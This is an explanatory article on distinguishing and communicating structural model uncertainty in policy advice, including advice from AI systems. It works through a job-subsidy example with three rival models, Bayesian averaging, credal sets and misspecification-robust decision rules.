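# Communicating structural model uncertainty from AI systems that advise on policy

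## Statistical and structural uncertainty in policy advice

A policy model is a simplified description of some part of the world, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that people use to estimate what a policy would do. For example, a finance ministry might use one to estimate how many jobs a wage subsidy would create. The estimate normally comes with a margin of error, which shows how far off the estimate might be if the model is right but usually doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

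Statisticians call doubt about the model itself structural uncertainty. Human advisers have long faced this problem and have often handled it badly. It has become more pressing because AI systems now do some of the work behind policy advice, and can produce a complete analysis, including a margin of error, without a person choosing the model.

### What a margin of error assumes

The most common margin of error is the 95% confidence interval. Suppose an analyst estimates from employment records that a subsidy created 8,000 jobs, with an interval from 4,100 to 11,900. The 95% means that if the analyst drew many new samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the subsidy had no effect. By convention, analysts treat a p-value under 0.05 as evidence against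 "no effect".

Both calculations need a model. The analyst has to decide which firms to compare with the subsidised ones, whether the effect is the same everywhere, and how the unexplained variation behaves. If the subsidised firms were already growing faster than the others, repeated samples will give much the same wrong answer, and far fewer than 95% of the intervals will contain the true effect.

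The standard formulas also assume that the analyst chose the model before looking at the data. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a simulation by J. L. Adams of what happens when this assumption fails. Adams generated data in which the outcome was unrelated to the predictors, then applied 114 model-building strategies, which differed in whether they removed outliers, selected variables or transformed the data. Valid p-values would have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables by one of two standard methods gave an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies gave averages below 0.001. An AI system can run a search like this in minutes.

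The US National Academies, in *Models, Uncertainty, and Confidence Intervals*, ask whether a confidence interval could be made wide enough to include doubt about the model. The alternative is to keep the interval for sampling error and report the rest in a sensitivity analysis, by rerunning the calculation under other assumptions. A confidence interval has an exact coverage probability, and it is hard to see how to assign an exact probability to "some other model." According to the National Academies, many analysts think that asking whether the interval can include this doubt is the same as asking whether two models are close enough to count as versions of one another.

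### How AI systems advise on policy

An AI adviser is an AI system whose analysis or recommendation informs a policy decision. It is usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. Some AI advisers summarise evidence, some analyse data, and some build or run simulations. The system's influence over the model used in the analysis varies considerably between these tasks.

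An AI adviser that summarises evidence inherits whatever models the original researchers used. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026), from the Stockholm Environment Institute, examines 81,758 summaries that language models extracted from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits. The extraction agreed with human coders about 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the evaluations themselves rested on sound models. *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes a prototype called Policy Atlas that grades the evidence for each intervention from one (anecdote) to five (a robust randomised trial with a large sample). Nesta is still developing tests of how reliable the grades are. The OECD's tool, which answers questions about countries' AI policies, is more cautious, and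 its *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* rules out ranking policies or judging their effectiveness.

Data analysis gives the system much more freedom. An AI analyst is an AI agent that carries out the whole analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report. The largest public experiment of this kind is the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. Its agents pick a research question, download public data, write the statistical code (mostly in R, according to *HLER* (2026)) and draft a complete paper. Another language model then compares papers in pairs, under instructions to penalise shallow work that lacks robustness checks. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human papers from leading economics journals. The human papers scored much higher, averaging 1743 on the Elo scale used in chess, against 1263 for the AI papers.

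An AI adviser that builds a simulation has to specify its structure, meaning who reacts to what and in which order. *AgentEconomist* (2026) presents a system that turns an economic intuition into a runnable computational experiment. One task in its user study concerns the effect of a universal basic income on how much people work and spend. *PolicySimEval* (2025) is a benchmark that includes 20 policy problems for agents to simulate from start to finish, each with an expert solution. These solutions are a reasonable standard for competence, though on a contested policy question the experts may disagree about the model's structure.

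### Kinds of uncertainty

Draper writes a model as a pair, M = (S, θ). S is the structure, which consists of the variables, the causal links between them, the form of the equations and the other assumptions. θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers that the structure does not specify. In a model where employment rises in proportion to the subsidy, the proportionality is part of S, and the number of jobs per million euros is part of θ.

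Structural uncertainty is doubt about S. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in θ once S is fixed. Statistical uncertainty is doubt about the quantity the decision depends on, assuming the model is right. It combines parameter uncertainty with the random variation the model allows for, and a confidence interval is the usual way to show it.

Usage varies between fields. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), climate economists commonly add scenario uncertainty, which is doubt about the conditions under which the model will apply, such as future population. They also speak of deep uncertainty, which Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, define as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model and its inputs. Deep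 uncertainty is the usual reason for using decision methods that do not assign a single probability to each model.

Randomness in the world is one of three things that are easy to confuse with structural uncertainty. A labour economist, for example, would treat whether a particular firm wins a large order next spring as a matter of chance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that such judgements depend on the model in use. A coin toss normally counts as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Changing a model's structure can therefore make apparently random outcomes predictable.

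Lack of data also causes uncertainty. With the same model structure S, a survey of 200 firms gives a wider interval than a survey of 20,000.

Uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question. A minister who asks whether the subsidy "works" might mean jobs at subsidised firms or jobs in the whole economy, after one year or after five. Two advisers who agree completely about how the economy functions could therefore give opposite answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose measuring this kind of uncertainty in a language model by how much the entropy (spread) of its answers falls on average when the user clarifies the question.

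In practice, the best way to tell these kinds of uncertainty apart is to ask what would remove them. The minister can clear up ambiguity in one sentence. A larger sample makes up for a lack of data. Randomness remains as long as the model and the means of observation stay the same. Resolving structural uncertainty requires evidence on a point where the rival models' predictions differ, and sometimes nobody can get that evidence before the decision.

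### What varying the parameters shows: CovidSim

CovidSim, written at Imperial College London, simulates an epidemic spreading through households, schools, universities and workplaces. Its projections, which the Imperial team set out in a paper that became known as Report 9, helped turn the British government away from herd immunity and towards suppression of the virus in the spring of 2020. A Dutch, British and Polish team later tested how much such projections depend on the simulation's inputs.

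The researchers counted 940 input parameters in CovidSim. With advice from its developers, they tested 60, and exploratory runs narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most. They replaced each of the 19 fixed values with a range, based on data or expert opinion, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In the scenario with stricter controls, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The program's current version projected 9,500. The new runs averaged about twice that, and the tail of the distribution reached five or six times the Report 9 number. Relative to its mean, the output varied about three times as much as the inputs did. In the other scenario, the ratio was about two.

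A single projection of 8,700 looked much more certain than it was. The exercise also showed where better measurement would help, because three inputs produced between half and two thirds of the variance: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before case isolation begins, and the effect of social distancing on contacts.

However, all 6,000 runs used the same program. The team stated that their results were conditional on the program's structure, which they could not change, and on the chosen scenario. If the virus spread by a route that CovidSim did not model, no setting of the 19 inputs would have revealed it. The distributions also did not fit the British death count well, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly.

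That mismatch does not prove that the structure was wrong. The team inferred that the epidemic had started earlier than Report 9 assumed, which is an error in the scenario. The Imperial group also had not claimed that their settings would match deaths in the following months; their main message was that the country would need several interventions at once. But a reader who took the 95% band as a prediction of what would happen in Britain would have misread it.

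Modellers in many fields tend to vary a model's inputs but leave its structure alone. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, note that most energy studies that explore uncertainty at all vary only the input data. This is partly because changing a model's structure may require a new program, whereas changing a parameter only requires another run. Models with different structures are also hard to compare, according to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025). In monetary policy, one study cited in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) found that ordinary parameter uncertainty hardly affects which interest-rate rule works best. By its own account, the study did not test models of the euro area very different from its own.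 Even within one model, the policy advice can depend on which parameter is uncertain. Söderström (2002) found that uncertainty about the immediate effect of policy favours caution, while uncertainty about how long inflation persists can favour a stronger response.

Statistical uncertainty can be larger than structural uncertainty. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compared a simple epidemic model with a more complex one and found that plausible changes to the complex model's parameters shifted its curves more than switching models did. Which uncertainty is larger depends on the case, and finding out requires at least two models.

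### A job subsidy and three rival models

In an invented example, a government is considering a subsidy for firms that hire workers. Let u be the subsidy's true effect on total employment, in thousands of jobs. Three models fitted to the same employment records produce three different estimates of u.

Model A compares subsidised firms with similar firms elsewhere and assumes that the subsidy affects nobody else. Its estimate is +8. Model B allows for displacement, in which subsidised firms take some workers and customers from their competitors, and its estimate is +2. Model C has stronger displacement and includes the taxes that pay for the scheme. Its estimate is -4. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 2, so each 95% interval extends about 3.9 (1.96 × 2) either side of the estimate.

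Model A therefore gives an interval from 4.1 to 11.9 (p < 0.001), Model B from -1.9 to 5.9 (p ≈ 0.32), and Model C from -7.9 to -0.1 (p just under 0.05). An adviser who correctly reported one model's result could tell the minister that the subsidy significantly raises employment (Model A), has no significant effect on it (Model B), or significantly lowers it (Model C).

The government can expand the subsidy to the whole country, run a pilot, or do nothing. The pilot has half the effect of full expansion, plus a fixed benefit of 0.5 for what the government learns from it.

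| Option | Payoff | Model A (u = 8) | Model B (u = 2) | Model C (u = -4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expansion | u | 8 | 2 | -4 |
| Pilot | 0.5u + 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | -1.5 |
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full expansion beats the pilot whenever u is above 1, and the pilot beats no programme whenever u is above -1. Full expansion is therefore the best option under Models A and B, no programme is best under Model C, and the pilot is not best under any of them.

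How much of the doubt about u comes from not knowing which model is right? Give each model i a weight πᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and write μᵢ for its estimate and σᵢ for its standard deviation. The overall mean μ̄ is the weighted average of the μᵢ. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and under model i the mean of u² is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Hence

V(u) = Σ πᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄²

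and, because Σ πᵢμᵢ² − μ̄² is the same as Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²,

V(u) = Σ πᵢσᵢ² + Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first sum is the average variance within the models, which is the statistical uncertainty. The second is the variance between the models' estimates, which is the structural uncertainty. Draper calls this split a model uncertainty audit, and observes that an analyst who picks one best model and treats it as true has in effect set the second sum to zero.

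With equal weights, the overall mean is (8 + 2 − 4)/3 = 2. The within-model variance is (4 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4, and the between-model variance is (6² + 0² + 6²)/3 = 24. The total variance is 28, of which 24/28, or 86%, is structural.

An AI adviser that runs only Model B would report "+2, plus or minus 3.9". The central figure happens to equal the average of all three models, but the interval reflects only 4 of the total variance of 28. A 95% range that includes all three models would run from about -6.9 to +10.9, more than twice as wide. That range still wouldn't show that the combined distribution has three peaks, with values near +5 or -1 less likely than values near any of the three estimates.

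The equal weights are an assumption. Rennels and colleagues, who compared 100 model structures for climate policy, object that equal weighting assumes there is no reason to favour one structure over another, which is not always true. Their main analysis averages over the parameter values within each structure and keeps the structures separate. For the subsidy, even putting 80% of the weight on Model A and 10% on each of the others leaves the between-model part at 14.8 out of 18.8, or 79% of the total.

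### Why more data may not help

Suppose the government collects four times as many employment records. Standard errors usually fall with the square root of the sample size, so each model's standard deviation drops from 2 to 1 and the within-model variance drops from 4 to 1. If the three estimates and their weights stay the same, the between-model variance is still 24. The structural share of the total variance rises to 96%, while any report based on a single model now looks twice as precise.

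New data reduce the between-model part of the uncertainty only if the models make different predictions about those data. Draper shows this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six models of how the risk of seal erosion depends on temperature and gave them equal starting weights. The data all but eliminated the model in which temperature had no effect, cutting its weight from about 17% to 0.5%. Three others, which differed only in the shape of the curve, fit the data about equally well, and each ended up with a weight of 28 to 30%. The curves of the five remaining models nearly coincided over the temperatures of past flights but diverged at 31°F, where the estimated probability of erosion at a given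 joint ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. More launches in mild weather would have made each model's estimates more precise but done little to show which model was right.

The extra structural uncertainty strengthened the argument against launching in that case but did not change the advice. With the subsidy, it does affect the advice, because Model C supports a different option.

The three subsidy models pose the same kind of problem as the shuttle curves. They can all match the records of subsidised firms and still predict different effects on everyone else. To distinguish between them, the government would need data on unsubsidised competitors or a comparison of whole regions with and without the scheme. A pilot in a few towns might reveal displacement within those towns, but it would show little about the effect of a nationwide tax rise, since a small pilot does not need one.

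Draper calculates that the space of all possible models for ten yes-or-no observations has more than 1,000 dimensions, and that this number grows exponentially with the number of observations. Information about which structure is right accumulates much more slowly, so some structural assumptions have to come from outside the data.

### Two difficult cases

A structural choice can often be rewritten as a parameter, which makes the distinction between the two less clear. Let d be the combined strength of the indirect effects, displacement and taxes, and set u = 8 − 12d. Models A, B and C then become a single model with one unknown parameter, where d is 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively. With equal weights on these values, d has a variance of 1/6, which contributes 144/6 = 24 to the variance of u. The total variance is still 28, but an adviser could now describe all of it as parameter uncertainty.

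Statisticians can turn a structural assumption into a parameter by placing the model inside a larger family. Fisher had analysed Darwin's measurements of plant heights on the assumption that the errors followed a normal distribution. In 1962 Box and Tiao treated the normal distribution as one member of a larger family of curves, identified by a parameter that they allowed to vary. Draper recommends this technique but concedes that there is often more than one way to divide the same model into structure and parameters.

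So the label depends on how the analyst writes the model down. The distinction still matters to some extent, for two reasons. First, rewriting the model adds new structure. The formula for u assumes that the indirect effects vary along a straight line, and it rules out anything beyond Model C. If d can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, instead of at three points, its contribution falls from 24 to 12, and the employment records give no reason to prefer either assumption. Second, a quantity like d may remain unknown however much data is collected. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) deals with parameters that the data can narrow down only to a set of values. Choosing a single value from the set is then partly arbitrary, and the economist Charles Manski calls it as-if optimization when a policymaker optimises as if that value were true.

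Readers of a policy report need to know which assumptions the analyst varied and which stayed fixed. A parameter left at its default value, as most of CovidSim's were, does not widen the uncertainty interval, and neither does an equation that nobody questioned.

The other case, in which every available model contains the same error, is worse because no rewriting helps with it. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the price of oil using ten leading models. In the group's reference scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and Draper calculates an implied 90% range across models of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. He cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

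Draper then repeated the exercise with the Forum's other 11 scenarios and an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. He argues that decision makers who saw this wider distribution would have hedged much more, and that all the information needed to produce it existed in 1980. That seems right, but $13 was still below the 1st percentile of the wider distribution, which was about $14. Elder and colleagues recount a different oversight that energy modellers later shared. Around 2000, the modellers' projections largely left out solar panels, which are now central to energy planning.

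The variance split cannot detect an error of this kind. Suppose firms relabel existing jobs as new ones to claim the subsidy, which inflates all three estimates by 5. The correct figures are then +3, -3 and -9. The within-model and between-model parts are still 4 and 24, but the average effect falls from +2 to -3, and Model B's estimate now supports having no programme. The between-model part measures how far the available models disagree, so it can be small even when they are all wrong.

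AI analysts may be prone to this, though the evidence is indirect. Zampa found that the AI papers in the Zurich project scored better the closer they were to well-studied areas of economics. The few human papers showed no comparable pattern. A language model assigned the scores, so the result may partly reflect that model's biases. But if AI analysts do their best work with familiar methods, several of them could easily reach the same answer by making the same conventional assumption, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

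Draper considered setting aside some probability for "other", meaning a model that nobody has thought of. He concluded that the problem of how much to set aside, and where in the range of outcomes to put it, has no solution.

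## Whether a single probability can express doubt about the model

The three subsidy models lead to different conclusions about whether the scheme creates jobs, but the government still has to choose between full expansion, a pilot and no programme. The simplest way to combine the models is to give each one a probability of being right and average their estimates, weighted by those probabilities. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think this is also the correct way. Most of their critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that anyone can justify the weights, or that the average is enough to base a decision on.

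### The Bayesian argument

The argument for using a single probability rests on three assumptions. The first is that a rational adviser has some degree of belief in each model, even if the adviser has never written it down. The second is that these beliefs follow the rules of probability, so they can serve as weights and be updated with evidence. The third is that a decision requires only the weighted average of each option's results across the models.

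Bayesian model averaging puts this into two formulas. Let P(Mᵢ) be the adviser's belief in model i before seeing the data D. After seeing the data, the belief becomes

P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

and the probability of an effect u is the weighted average of the probabilities that the models give it:

P(u | D) = Σᵢ P(u | Mᵢ, D) P(Mᵢ | D).

A model gains weight if it made the observed data more probable than its rivals did. If Model A made the employment records twice as probable as Models B and C did, equal starting weights would become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the average effect would rise from 2 to 3.5. But if all three models fit the records equally well, the weights do not change, and the adviser's prior beliefs determine the average.

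With equal weights, full expansion has an expected payoff of 2, the pilot 1.5 and no programme 0. The payoffs are linear in u, so only the average effect matters. A Bayesian adviser would recommend full expansion.

In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote the philosopher John Broome's advice for climate policy, even where firm probabilities are lacking: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

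### Where the weights come from

Insurers who cover hurricane damage face this problem every year. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes how a leading modelling firm, Risk Management Solutions, combines 13 models of how often hurricanes reach the American coast. Some assume that the Atlantic alternates between active and quiet periods. Others attribute the quiet 1970s and 1980s to particles in the air, mostly from volcanoes, and therefore predict more hurricanes in future. The firm averages the models, weighting each by how well it predicts past hurricane activity.

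The standard database contains only about 300 storms to score the models against, a third of them major, while the British regulator expects insurers to fail at most once in 200 years. The weights also depend on the formula for scoring predictions. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology lists more than 50 scoring rules and related techniques, and experts disagree about which to use. An insurer who picks one has to side with some experts over others, which is the problem the weights were supposed to solve. Roussos and colleagues conclude that averages are a reliable guide only when the uncertainty is small, there is enough data to score the models, and different scoring rules give similar results. The job subsidy fails to meet at least the first two conditions.

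Giving every model equal weight is also a subjective assessment, as Nguyen (2024) points out in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*. The result also depends on how the adviser counts the models. Suppose a colleague splits Model A into two versions with slightly different comparison groups, both of which give +8. The equally weighted average rises from 2 to (8 + 8 + 2 − 4)/4 = 3.5, although nobody has learned anything about the subsidy. An AI adviser that can produce dozens of variants of a model in an afternoon could easily shift an average this way by accident.

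Bayesians reply that every policy choice implies some weights, and that nobody can check those weights if they are left unstated. A minister who chooses full expansion is acting as if the average effect were above 1, and one who chooses no programme is acting as if it were below -1.

This is a good reply to an AI adviser that recommends an option but won't say how probable it considers each model. However, choosing full expansion shows only that the average is above 1, which many sets of weights would produce. It doesn't show that the minister held any particular weights beforehand. The reply also applies only to whoever makes the choice, and an adviser can work out which weights support which option and leave the choice to the minister.

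### When every model on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging divides all the probability among the models it is given. If the right model isn't among them, more data will just move the weight towards whichever wrong model fits best. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) recounts that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory outside "small worlds", where the decision maker can list all the relevant possibilities.

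*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes a hypothetical world, model-land, in which researchers compare models only with other models and know all the models' imperfections. Probabilities are well defined in model-land, but it is a mistake to treat them as probabilities in the real world, where something that no model can simulate may happen. For example, the models that many central banks used before the 2007–8 financial crisis had no financial sector, so a banking collapse may have been impossible in model-land.

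Thompson and Smith object to averaging partly on mathematical grounds. Bayesian methods are good at narrowing down an unknown parameter, which is a number, but a model's structure is a function, and they argue that it is not at all clear how to put a relevant probability distribution on the space of possible functions. Nor is it clear why a handful of imperfect models should represent a probability distribution of future outcomes. They add that in chaotic systems such as the weather, slightly wrong equations can eventually produce wildly wrong forecasts, even from perfect starting data. That need not be true of the subsidy models, which are simple, but the point about functions still applies to them.

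Forecasters can learn how far to trust a model by testing its predictions repeatedly, as they do with tomorrow's weather. For one-off questions, they have to rely on expert judgement. In an example from Thompson and Smith, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took the range that contained 90% of the model results for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. The Bank of England made no such correction when it presented the fan charts in its forecasts as probabilities.

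A Bayesian can welcome the IPCC's adjustment, because two thirds is still a probability and Bayesian theory doesn't require an adviser to copy probabilities directly from a model. The objection is therefore to trusting the list of models, and only indirectly to using probabilities. But someone still has to choose the size of the adjustment. The IPCC's experts had worked for years on the models they were correcting. A minister would have little reason to trust an AI adviser's correction without a track record on similar questions, and a national job subsidy is close to a one-off.

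The Covid-19 pandemic provides an example of advisers leaving out this step. Report 9, which was based on the CovidSim simulation, predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted against the virus. CovidSim had no care homes, where the disease later did disproportionate harm, and no essential workers. Nguyen notes that the report tested different parameter values and policies but did not discuss how the simulation might differ from the actual country. A warning on the government's website described the results as illustrative but didn't distinguish doubt about the model from doubt about its inputs.

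The government's modelling advisers did better in one respect, because they drew on four papers whose models had different structures and gave their joint conclusions in words such as "likely" instead of exact figures. But they didn't explain how they got from four models to one view. Nguyen wants modellers to say what they expect to happen in the real world: "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". This requires no new data or computing power, so it was possible even in March 2020.

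### What the average leaves out

Suppose all three models estimate an effect of +2 for a second subsidy. With equal weights, the average effect and the Bayesian recommendation are the same as for the first subsidy. Most ministers would still want to know whether the models agreed.

Bradley and colleagues discuss a similar comparison from the philosopher Karl Popper. One coin has come up heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. Many people would rather bet on the first coin, whether the bet is on heads or tails. No single probability can explain this preference, because a person would have to think that the unknown coin has less than a 50% chance of heads and also less than a 50% chance of tails, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

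A Bayesian can argue that it is a mistake to prefer betting on a coin known to be fair over one whose bias is unknown, because tossing a separate fair coin to decide which side to back gives exactly a 50% chance of winning even with the unknown coin. This argument works for bets but is less convincing for policy, since a government can't usually choose at random between a subsidy and its opposite.

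Bayesians can also deal with spread in the ordinary way, by assuming that the decision maker is averse to risk. But ordinary risk aversion treats all variance alike, whether it comes from small samples or from rival models. The "smooth ambiguity" rule of the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, which Bradley and colleagues describe, separates the two. It calculates an option's expected payoff under each model, applies a function φ that gives extra importance to bad results, and only then takes the average:

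V = Σ πᵢ φ(expected payoff under model i).

Suppose φ doubles losses. With equal weights, full expansion scores (8 + 2 − 8)/3 ≈ 0.7 and the pilot scores (4.5 + 1.5 − 3)/3 = 1. The pilot now scores highest, although it is not the best option under any of the three models. It scores highest whenever φ multiplies losses by a factor between 1.6 and 4. The weights haven't changed, so the minister could not have learned this from the average of 2.

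### Sets of probabilities

Smooth ambiguity still requires exact weights, so an adviser who can't defend them could instead report every set of weights that seems reasonable. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley in defining a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Both occur at corners of the set, so if the number of corners is finite, only those need checking.

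Suppose that each subsidy model may have any weight from 0.1 to 0.7, as long as the three weights add up to 1. The average effect is lowest when Model C has as much weight as possible and Model A as little as possible:

0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1.6.

It is highest with the weights of A and C exchanged:

0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5.6.

The best option changes at averages of 1 and -1. The range from -1.6 to 5.6 includes both points, so each option is best under some of the permitted weights.

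This describes the disagreement honestly, but it doesn't settle which option to choose. A minister could follow a well-known rule, maximin expected utility, and choose the option whose worst expected payoff is highest. The worst expected payoffs are -1.6 for full expansion, -0.3 for the pilot and 0 for no programme, so the minister would do nothing. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule arguably too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst case.

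A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. For the subsidy, it selects full expansion if the worst case gets less than 64% of the weight, the pilot if it gets 64% to 92%, and no programme if it gets more. The minister no longer needs exact weights for the models but has to choose an exact weight for the worst case, which may not be any easier.

The size of the set matters just as much. If the adviser allowed weights from 0 to 1, the worst average would be -4, and a single pessimistic model could block almost any policy. If the adviser allowed only weights close to one third, the set would behave much like a single probability. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley argues that the prevailing theories treat the size of the set as given, even though the decision maker has to choose it.

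### Letting the stakes decide how wide the set should be

The economist Brian Hill's confidence approach gives a partial answer by using several nested sets. The smallest contains the adviser's best estimate, and each larger set allows more possibilities, so the adviser can be more confident that it contains the truth. The decision maker judges how much is at stake and uses a "cautiousness" function to convert the stakes into a required level of confidence. They then apply a rule such as maximin to the smallest set that reaches this level.

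Applied to the subsidy, with invented ranges for the weights, the approach works like this:

| Confidence required | Weight allowed on each model | Range of average effect | Worst expected payoff: expansion / pilot / no programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 2 | 2 / 1.5 / 0 | Full expansion |
| Medium | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.5 / 0.75 / 0 | Pilot |
| High | 0.1 to 0.7 | -1.6 to 5.6 | -1.6 / -0.3 / 0 | No programme |

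Low confidence may be enough to justify expanding the subsidy if it is cheap and easy to cancel, but the same evidence may justify only a pilot, or nothing, if the subsidy would commit the government for a decade. Neither expected-value theory nor plain maximin can produce this pattern, because multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand does not change what either one recommends.

Roussos and colleagues use an invented insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. Holding the capital costs $5,000 a year, and the insurer adds the expected damages to get a minimum price. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%, for a price of $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average probability sometimes double it, which raises the price to $6,440. For moderately high stakes, the confidence approach gives a range of 0.68% to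 0.76%. The cautious insurer uses the top of that range and charges $5,760, only $40 more than the price based on the average. The insurer has a reason for this increase, whereas the underwriters have none for doubling.

The approach needs only a ranking of confidence levels, not exact numbers for them, so it suits the IPCC, which qualifies its probability ranges with confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". However, *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of a related proposal by the same three researchers, argues that the IPCC could not apply their model coherently and might mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) respond to a comment that recommended against adopting the proposal. They describe the proposal as an incremental way to make IPCC findings more consistent and more useful for decisions.

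The choices in the table also depend on where the adviser draws the boundaries between levels. If medium confidence covered weights from 0.3 to 0.4, the worst average would be 1.4 and the choice would be full expansion. The adviser therefore has to give reasons for the boundaries, and preferably set them before seeing which option those boundaries lead to.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

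All the sets so far contain only mixtures of Models A, B and C, so they don't allow for the possibility that all three are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate three kinds of uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the right model is known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several models is right. Misspecification means that the models are only approximations, so the right one may not be among them. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe ambiguity as doubt about the weights on the models and misspecification as doubt about the probabilities that each model gives to outcomes.

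Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start with a set Q of models that someone has proposed for a substantive reason. They then also consider every other probability distribution p, with a penalty that grows with its distance from Q. In the most tractable version, the value of an option is

V = minₚ { expected payoff under p + λ · min R(p‖q) },

where the second minimum is over the models q in Q. R is the relative entropy, a measure of how much p differs from q, which is zero when they are the same. The number λ controls the penalty. A small λ makes distant distributions count for more, and so represents a greater fear that the models are wrong.

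If a payoff has a normal distribution under a model, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, allowing for misspecification of that model reduces the payoff's value from μ to μ − σ²/(2λ). For the subsidy, σ is 2 for full expansion and 1 for the pilot. With λ = 1, this adjustment lowers the value of full expansion by 2 and the value of the pilot by 0.5 under every model. The formula then takes each option's lowest value across the models, which is −6 for full expansion, −2 for the pilot and 0 for no programme.

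That is again very cautious, but a minister can fear misspecification without being pessimistic about which model is best. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) stresses that the framework can separate these two attitudes. The minister could make the same deductions for misspecification and then average over the three models with equal weights. The average for full expansion would fall from 2 to 0 and the average for the pilot from 1.5 to 1, so the minister would choose the pilot.

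When an analyst applies the method this simply, its advice can change just because the sample grows. If the government collects four times as much data, σ halves and the deductions shrink to a quarter of their size. Full expansion is then worth 1.5 and the pilot about 1.4, so the advice switches back to expansion, even though the new data may have revealed nothing about whether the models are right. To avoid this, the analyst would have to lower λ as the sample grew, and the formula doesn't determine by how much. An analyst can also allow for too much misspecification. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set of possible errors is too large, there may be little of value left to say about the decision.

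Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues distinguish between two rankings, which is more directly useful for an AI adviser. The first puts one option above another only if it is better under every model in Q, after allowing for misspecification. This ranking is usually incomplete, and for the subsidy it is empty because Models A and C disagree about every pair of options. The second ranking is complete, because someone has to choose. Moving from the first ranking to the second depends on attitudes to risk and doubt, so an AI adviser could report the first as a finding and leave that step to the minister.

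### Reporting the thresholds

When the first ranking is empty, the adviser can still explain what the choice depends on. For the subsidy, it could report that full expansion is best if the average effect is more than 1,000 extra jobs, no programme is best if the average is a loss of more than 1,000 jobs, and the pilot is best in between. It could add that the three models predict changes of +8,000, +2,000 and -4,000 jobs, and that reasonable weights put the average between -1,600 and +5,600.

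By contrast, a report that the average effect is +2,000 jobs supports full expansion but doesn't show how easily that conclusion could change. Moving just over 8 percentage points of weight from Model A to Model C would lower the average to the threshold of 1,000, and few people could defend their weights to within 8 points.

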